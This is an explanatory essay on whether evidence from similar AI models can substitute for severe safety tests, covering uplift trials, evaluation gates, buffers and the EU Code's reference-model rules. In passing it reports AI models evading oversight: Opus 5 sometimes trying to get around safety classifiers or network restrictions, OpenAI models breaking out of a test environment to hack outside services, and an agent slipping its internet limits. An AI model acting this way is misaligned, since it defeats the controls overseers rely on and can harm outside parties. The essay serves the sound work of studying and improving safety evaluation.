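# When evidence from similar AI models can replace the most demanding safety test

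## What the demanding test is and why developers want to skip it

Companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier models) test each new one for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it, and sometimes before training it further. They check, for example, whether it can help someone make biological weapons, how skilled it is at breaking into computer networks, and whether it tends to act against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Some of these tests run automatically and take a few days at most. Others require laboratories, outside experts and months of work, and these usually reveal the most. A developer that has run such a test on one model will often argue that the next model is similar enough to skip it.

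In that argument, the *candidate model* is the new model being considered for release or further training. The *reference model* is one that has already been assessed. *Indirect evidence* is evidence about the candidate from tests of other models. How well such evidence can replace the missing test depends on what that test would have measured.

### How a model is made and what testers measure

Developers first pretrain a frontier model by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.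 This further training adds much of the model's skill at long tasks such as programming, and it also shapes what the model does when nobody has told it exactly how to behave.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, covers snapshots from several points in training and a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Customers may also get more than one version. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Fable runs with classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. So it takes some care to say which model a test result belongs to.

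Safety tests measure capability, propensity or safeguards. Capability is what a model can do when testers try hard to draw it out with better prompts, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Propensity is what a model tends to do. For example, Anthropic monitored Opus 5 in internal use and found it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusal training, misuse filters and limits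 on access, and testers measure them by trying to get past them. To measure capability, testers have to remove the safeguards first, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model is refusing or unable to do the task.

### Light tests and severe tests

A *light test* is a cheap, usually automated test that a developer can run on every version of a model, but it misses more than the demanding test does. A typical example is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that comparing models on mostly automated benchmarks takes days, and that checking whether a model removes a particular obstacle to causing harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold.

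A *severe test* is one that a dangerous model would very probably fail, so passing it is strong evidence of safety. The usual candidates are slow. In a human uplift trial, people attempt a task with or without the model, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries. A developer can also train a copy of the model to refuse less and to do better at the dangerous subject, because a determined misuser might manage the same. It can also give the model to outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 on simulated computer networks before release.

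Light tests are becoming less informative, because once every frontier model outscores human experts, a high score no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk, well above the scores of human experts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

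The format of a test can also hide differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one right answer. When they had to pick all the right answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

### Two uplift trials

Anthropic ran an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, for an uplift of 2.53 times. The uplift for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model in the same family, was 1.70 times,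 but that group used an early snapshot that was probably weaker than the finished model.

Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but the company judged the result too close to that threshold to rule out danger and released the model with stronger protections. It also considers a written plan a much weaker proxy for the real task than lab work.

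*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They came to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 77 could use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

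Four of the 77 participants with AI access (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant, contrary to what most of the expert forecasters had expected. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

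Novices gained much more from AI in tests on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Lack of hands-on skill may be only part of the reason they did worse in the laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found from the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks that the models had often given wrong advice, including at a planning step that needs only a computer. This weakens the case that screen tests exaggerate the danger. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the reassuring laboratory result may hold only for the models of mid-2025. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as reference models.

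### What a pass is worth

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo (2025) defines a severe test precisely. Data support a hypothesis H on two conditions. H must agree with the data, meaning it passes the test, and there must be a high probability that H "would not have passed the test so well, were H false". If H is "this model is safe", the second condition means that a dangerous model would probably have failed.

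One way to put a number on this is to compare how often safe and dangerous models would pass:

P(pass | safe) / P(pass | dangerous)

The bar means "given that the model is". Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the pass carries no information about whether the model is safe. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the model is safe before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

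Take a candidate with a 10% chance of being dangerous, so that the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of safety. Suppose that 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones would pass some light test. The ratio is 1.5, the odds move to 13.5 to 1, and the chance of danger falls only to about 7%. Now suppose that 90% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones would pass a severe test. The ratio is 18, the odds become 162 to 1, and the chance of danger drops to about 0.6%. (Whether that remaining doubt justifies yet another test depends also on what a mistake would cost.)

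Those percentages are invented. Real ones are hard to get because nobody keeps a stock of models known to be dangerous to try a test on. The laboratory trial allows a closer estimate. Given how few participants finished, Hong and colleagues calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. A model that tripled the odds would therefore have passed 27% of the time. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless model would pass about 95% of the time.

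| Test | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes | Ratio | Chance of danger after a pass (10% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light test, invented figures | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Laboratory trial, if "dangerous" means doubled odds | 95% | 64% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Laboratory trial, if "dangerous" means tripled odds | 95% | 27% | 3.5 | 3% |
| Laboratory trial with the 90% detection rate its designers planned for | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 1% |
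| Severe test, invented figures | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.6% |

Judged only as a pass or fail, the largest trial of its kind was about as good as a mediocre quiz at testing for a doubling of the odds of success. The full result gives more detail. The AI group finished slightly less often than the controls, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Tripled odds would put that ratio at about 2.65, just outside the interval, while doubled odds would put it at about 1.9, well inside. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

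Mayo made the general point in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), on the blog Error Statistics, that severity belongs to a claim that has passed a test, and that it is a mistake to call the test itself severe. "Severe test" is a convenient shorthand, but anyone who uses it should be able to say which danger the test is severe against.

Mayo would also object to the likelihood ratio, because it compares only two hypotheses and may leave out others. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" is infinite, but one swan is hardly a test of the 90% claim. Similarly, "dangerous" covers many different kinds of model, and the ratio's denominator, the probability of the evidence if the model is dangerous, can be right for only one kind at a time.

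Mayo also objects that a ratio computed from the final data alone stays the same however many attempts it took to get them. The ratio above avoids this problem only if both probabilities describe the whole procedure. Suppose a developer runs the light test under three settings and reports whichever run the model passes. If the runs are independent, a dangerous model gets a pass 94% of the time and a safe one 99.9% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.07, so a reported pass is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

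### Why developers leave the test out

Money is a smaller obstacle than time or expertise. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, whereas a company typically has days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the pace has not slowed. In 2026, Anthropic published its system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 less than four weeks apart. METR considers the main barrier to be the shortage of people who know how to organise such a study. Trials with teams of experts instead of novices would be even harder to staff.

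A more principled reason to skip the test is that it adds little when everyone can foresee the result. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier of capability, because the trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running large studies periodically and applying the results to representative models. METR proposes perhaps two rounds a year, with benchmarks in between, but only where a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release.

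Developers were already skipping the test, or releasing models before it was ready, when new models came out less often. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview while still developing a laboratory evaluation, and offered three multiple-choice tests as an early indication. A critic on the blog Planned Obsolescence found them largely inconclusive. On one, the model scored 81% against about 79% for experts with internet access. On another, OpenAI gave no expert score. The model fell clearly short of experts only on the third, scoring 39% against their 60%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial.

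### The comparisons they offer instead

The most comfortable substitute for the test is a comparison with a stronger model that has already taken it. If the reference model can do everything the candidate can, and its risk was acceptable, the candidate's should be too, provided the candidate has any safeguards the reference model needed. Anthropic made this argument for Opus 5, using Claude Mythos 5 as the reference model. The argument holds only if the ranking is correct in the relevant field. On automated chemical and biological tests, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 and sometimes scored slightly higher, and Anthropic relied on further evidence to rank it lower. A capability ranking also doesn't show how inclined a model is to act harmfully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the company's strongest model, rates the risk from the model's own conduct as very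 low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

A developer that uses a weaker predecessor as the reference model has to argue that the new model has improved too little to matter. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this argument when both models are far from any threshold, because the new model would still be far from it even if the measurements were badly off. The argument becomes unreliable close to a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may reflect a real gain in dangerous ability.

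The remaining option is to compare against another company's model, which will appeal most to a developer that has never run a severe test of its own. But companies set up and score the same benchmark differently, and an outsider seldom knows how the other model was trained or how hard its testers pushed it. European rules also set conditions on which models may be used for comparison. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so its result describes the mid-2025 frontier as a whole rather than any particular model.

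All these comparisons use light tests to show that the two models are alike, but a dangerous model has a fair chance of passing a light test. Two models can score the same on it and still differ in what the severe test would have revealed. In Anthropic's 2025 results, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored below the older Sonnet 3.7 on a multiple-choice virology test, and Opus 4 scored only slightly above Sonnet 3.7. Yet in the uplift trial, both newer models helped participants more (1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, against 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7). The groups were small, so the gap between the two Sonnets may be noise, and scores on some of the other automated tests did reflect the jump to Opus 4. But a developer who had only the virology test would have had little reason to run the trial.

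## How staged scaling with gated evaluations works

Without rules set in advance, a developer would have to decide whether to run the severe test when a light test had already given a reassuring result and a release date was approaching. The larger companies have therefore written such rules. They scale models up in stages separated by *gates*, and a model can pass a gate only after a specified assessment has given an acceptable result. Usually the companies run the light tests on every model and use the results to determine which models also need the full assessment.

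### From one gate to the next

The developer first divides scaling into steps, often measured in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's rules for dangerous models, defines it by performance. A model's effective compute has grown fourfold if the model improves on the relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the original training computation, even if the improvement came entirely from a better method. Steps can also follow stages of a model's life, such as the end of pretraining, first use inside the company and public release.

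The developer then sets trigger points during scaling, runs light tests at each and compares the results with a threshold it chose beforehand. The threshold can be a score that suggests dangerous ability, or a certain amount of improvement over a model that has already had the full assessment. Scaling continues unless the results exceed the threshold, in which case the developer has to do the full assessment.

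Under version 2.2, that assessment had four parts. Anthropic had to map the ways people might use the model to cause a catastrophe and argue that it had missed no serious ones. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not elicit those skills from a copy of the model without safeguards. It also had to informally forecast how far additional training and better elicitation would raise the test results before the next full assessment. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month of the assessment being triggered.

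If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It had to add stronger safeguards and confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use temporary substitutes, such as blocking some answers or keeping the model on an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the danger was theft, delete the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model).

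Anthropic could also have to pause training. When a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it had to compare any model still in pretraining with that model, and pause training if the new one was already as capable. This rule used indirect evidence to justify caution, since the older model's results were enough to pause the new model's training without a severe test.

### Why tests need a buffer

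A pass at one gate has to cover everything that happens before the next. Suppose a developer tests a model at an effective compute of 100 and will test again at 400. The model has to remain safe throughout that range, because nobody will test it in between. Better elicitation can also raise its abilities without any more pretraining, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what the model can do.

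Let *k* be the growth in effective compute between tests, *g* the extra gain from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and *e* the factor by which the test may understate the model. The buffer *b* is the distance that a passing model must keep from the dangerous level. It has to satisfy

b ≥ k × g × e

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set *k* at 4 and *b* at 6, which left a factor of 1.5 for *g* and *e* together. If better elicitation were worth a doubling of training computation, the model could grow by a factor of 8 before the next test and use up the whole buffer.

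A buffer like this is hard to measure because the developer has no model with six times the effective compute to test. The developer has to estimate from earlier models how quickly a score rises with effective compute, and decide which score would be dangerous. It then sets the alarm at the score it expects from a model with a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous score. If it gets either the rate or the dangerous score wrong, it will set the alarm at the wrong score.

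A simpler method is to test for an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one, and treat it as a warning. Version 2.2 did this for automated AI research. If a model could not independently complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks, Anthropic considered it safe to conclude that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. That conclusion depends on the skills appearing in the expected order, with enough time between them to act.

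### How Anthropic's rules changed

The first policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance, and its policy page still lists the shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also replaced the specified autonomy tasks with others, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

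Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. The three days hardly matter, but the weak elicitation and the missing buffer make each other worse. Weak elicitation makes a test more likely to understate the model's capabilities, and a buffer protects against that. The company argued that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, so rough predictions were enough for the time being, but it conceded that it might need quantitative ones later.

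The revised policy dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes a history of every version, explains that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. The company had also found that testing every three months pushed its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it doubled the interval to six months. Both reasons are sensible, but the changes left a longer gap between tests with only an informal forecast to cover it.

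The new rule, which version 2.2 kept, required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model qualified if automated tests in the dangerous fields showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic based the second condition on time because it could not measure those improvements. The executive in charge of the policy could order a full assessment anyway. Otherwise, under the policy, "no further testing is necessary".

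The rule compared each model with the last one *fully assessed*, not the last one released, so increases in effective compute accumulated across models. Suppose every new model has three times the effective compute of its predecessor. The first has 3 times the compute of the reference model and does not trigger a full assessment, but the second has 9 times and does. If the rule had compared each model with its immediate predecessor, the increase would have been threefold every time, and compute would never have triggered a full assessment, however far the models had moved from the last one Anthropic fully assessed.

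Even so, a model with 3.9 times the effective compute of the reference model, released five months later, needed no full assessment. A model that had become much better at one dangerous task also needed none if the automated tests did not cover that task or if their scores had already reached their maximum. The rule considered only capability, so it would not have required an assessment of a model that was no more capable but more inclined to act against instructions. A fourfold gain was also risky for a model just below a threshold, though the responsible executive could set a lower limit on further training in that case.

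By early 2026 the full assessment no longer gave clear answers in some areas. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already made that model the reference point for reports on sabotage risk, promising one for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not the new model crossed the threshold.

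Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, changed what happens when a model fails a gate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic no longer promises this unconditionally, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it says it may pause in others.

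Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of automated research or serious misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

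The policy does not define "significantly" numerically. A moderately improved model gets a system card at release, but the overall risk assessment need not cover it until the next report. Because a report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, a model released just after that date could be left out of the assessment for almost seven months. A public model that is no more capable but behaves worse does not meet the first condition, and it meets the second only if Anthropic also uses it internally.

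The choice of comparison model is also less restricted. A new model can be compared with any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly, including in a system card, even if that analysis relied on comparison with an older model. Version 2.2 prevented such chains of comparisons by requiring the comparison model to have taken the full assessment.

Testing at fixed calendar intervals also becomes less reliable as AI progress speeds up, because models can change more between tests. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with effective compute that grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* (2026), METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

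| Time between assessments | Growth at 9-fold a year | Growth at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Six months | 3 times | 9 times |
| Seven months | 3.6 times | 13 times |

At the faster rate, a model would outgrow the old sixfold buffer in about five months.

### OpenAI's two tiers and the European trigger points

OpenAI divides its capability tests into "scalable evaluations", which are automated, and "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. Every model the framework covers takes the scalable evaluations before release. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each of these in advance, a score that may mean the model has reached a dangerous level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deep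 dive.

Because the line is a fixed score, a series of small improvements will eventually cross it, whichever models came before. The safeguard therefore depends on how well the automated test tracks the danger. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. If it does, and the test is as weak as the invented light test, which 60% of dangerous models pass, most dangerous models would never face the severe test. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check that the scalable evaluations still work, but the framework sets no interval for them.

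The framework covers new frontier models intended for release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their capability has risen unexpectedly. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or compresses a model that had not crossed its "High" threshold, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

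A gain can't count as unexpected until someone has measured it. The exemption also fits poorly with OpenAI's observation that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training, so a model fine-tuned from a safe one may differ from it more than their shared origin suggests.

Most of these tests come before release. During development, OpenAI tests a snapshot only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

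The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a broader range of triggers for testing. Developers who follow Measure 1.2 of its safety chapter run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define themselves. These can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, and its tools and permissions. Connecting an unchanged model to the internet could therefore trigger a new test, which a rule based on training compute would not require. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework to align its practices with the Code.

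If the results of the light tests give cause for concern, the developer must test more widely or deeply, or repeat the full assessment. Either way, it must do a full assessment before putting the model on the European market, though it may reuse parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Measure 1.2 does not specify the spacing of the trigger points or the size of the buffer, so a developer that spaces the points widely can let a model change a great deal between tests. A separate provision relaxes the requirements for models similar to one already assessed.

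### Training on hold in 2026

In 2026, events forced companies to apply gates to training as well as release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the break-in and suggested that no frontier developer had previously slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

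OpenAI set out its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company was using smaller training runs and evaluations to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. Some of the training and testing of Astra had resumed under the new security rules, but many jobs had yet to meet them.

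Part of the response was a gate that operates continuously. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and refer suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. Here, too, the rule compares a model with a reference model, but a model that meets the threshold gets an extra safeguard instead of skipping a test. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

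It is less clear that OpenAI applied the gate in its own framework. The framework calls for a halt once a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached it, and continued some of the model's training. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, failing to rule out a threshold counted as crossing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI may have good reasons to revise rules that mostly date from 2023, but a gate gives less assurance if the company changes it just as a model reaches it.

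The slowdown delayed Astra only briefly, and OpenAI released it around the start of September, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Citing the Wall Street Journal, Exame adds that the company abandoned the release of Astra's successor later that month because it had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI has since said that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news report, connects that pause to a series of security breaches. In one, an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images.

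CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The delay let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no incident prompted these steps.

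At the same time, the company announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to develop later models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. It also gives testers time with a model before it can influence its successor.

Fourteen days is enough for automated benchmarks and perhaps for a targeted study, but it is about half the time Anthropic allowed for a full assessment under version 2.2. Amodei has recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, which would be long enough for a full assessment but hardly long enough to organise, run and analyse a laboratory trial like the one in 2025. Anthropic says it may lengthen the 14-day period over time.

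Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as first steps towards rules he would like to see in law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the measures to be in the right direction but not to go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably international agreement.

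### Whether outsiders can verify a pause

Outsiders have trouble telling a pause from a change of plan. If a company moves a training run from November to January, they can't recognize the delay because only the company has seen the original schedule. They also can't distinguish a run that never started from one that the company kept quiet. It can be just as hard to tell whether a pause has ended. Webtekno noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI's September pause was still in force, and that the company's leaders had proposed no mechanism to enforce the limits they were recommending. Investors want new models quickly, which gives a company a reason to interpret its own promises loosely.

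The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which he argues would let them check in detail whether a company follows the practices it claims. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR. But a critic on the blog thezvi reports that companies have not yet given such evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had told the administration about its plan to delay Astra, which shows that OpenAI made the commitment but not whether it kept it.

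A reviewer therefore shouldn't give a developer much credit for pausing alone. The work done during the pause is easier to judge, because the developer can provide test results, records of repaired security flaws and the monitoring system's error rates.

### What small runs can show about a large one

OpenAI has to base its decision about its largest run on indirect evidence, because the candidate model does not exist yet. The smaller runs are the closest reference models available.

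Bad results from a small run are informative. If a model learns to cheat because a task rewards cheating, the task will still have that flaw in the large run, and a more capable model will probably exploit it better. Engineers can also use small runs to stage security breaches and count how many the monitoring catches, or to check whether staff can stop a run within half an hour.

Good results are weaker evidence, partly because a large run has many more opportunities for something to go wrong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model never tries to escape in 100,000 task attempts across the small runs. If it tried on average 3 times per 100,000, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no escape attempts, so the developer can't exclude a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a large run of 10 million task attempts would produce about 300 escape attempts. To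 show with the same confidence that the large run would produce no more than one on average, the developer would need about 30 million task attempts without an escape attempt, three times as many as in the large run. The developer therefore still needs to monitor the large run, even if the small runs show no escape attempts.

That calculation also assumes that the model in the large run will behave the same way per attempt as the smaller ones did. A longer run gives it more chances to discover loopholes and more skill to use them, and an environment that contained a weaker model may not contain it. Exame reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that new capabilities may appear as pretraining improves but doesn't know what they will be. The safety results of Astra's successor also give reason not to assume that behaviour will stay as good from one model to the next.

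Testing models of several sizes and extending the trend helps if the trend is smooth, as Anthropic assumed in 2024. Even then, whether the trend looks smooth depends on what the developer measures. If a cyberattack needs ten steps in a row to succeed, a model that manages each step half the time completes the attack about once in a thousand tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time. A developer that recorded only completed attacks would see almost no successes in the small runs and then a sudden jump, while scoring each step would have shown the model's ability rising before then.

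Good results from small runs can justify starting the large run under close monitoring, but they cannot justify skipping tests of the model it produces. Once the large run is under way, its own snapshots are better reference models than those from any small run. The developer can test a snapshot, train for a limited amount longer and test again, so the buffer has to cover only the training between tests.

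## Choosing the comparison model under the European code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the most explicit written test of whether one model is similar enough to another for a company to rely on the other model's results. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the test in Appendix 2 of the safety and security chapter, published on 10 July 2025. A company can rewrite its own rules about when a new model needs a full assessment, as Anthropic has done several times, but the Code is harder for any one company to change.

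Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers must always consider four of them: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.

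The similarity test suits companies that release a family of models together. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk by the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Campos (2025) gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the effort goes into Opus. The test makes a general rule of the comparison with a stronger model that Anthropic made for Opus 5.

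### Which models can serve as the reference

The code's term for a reference model is *safe reference model*. A model qualifies separately for each systemic risk, so it might be a safe reference model for cyberattacks but not for loss of control.

The comparison model must either have been on the market before 10 July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and determines that they are acceptable. The developer must also have sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

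The developer making the comparison also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model, meaning enough knowledge of its architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and *affordances* (what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools or running many copies at once). The code presumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models, and into any other model if it has all the information needed to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.

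Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. A model can therefore lose its status after a serious incident or a worrying new test result.

A reference model may be safe only because of its safeguards, such as those Anthropic added for Opus 4. In that case, a developer can rely on the comparison only if the candidate model has equivalent safeguards.

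### When a candidate is similar enough

A candidate that passes the comparison is a *similarly safe or safer model*, again for a particular risk. The developer must first carry out risk identification for the candidate and find no reasonably foreseeable ways of causing harm that are materially different from the reference model's. The comparison would probably fail, even between models with identical abilities, if the reference model were available only through the company's servers but anyone could download the candidate. Users could then strip the candidate's safeguards on their own computers.

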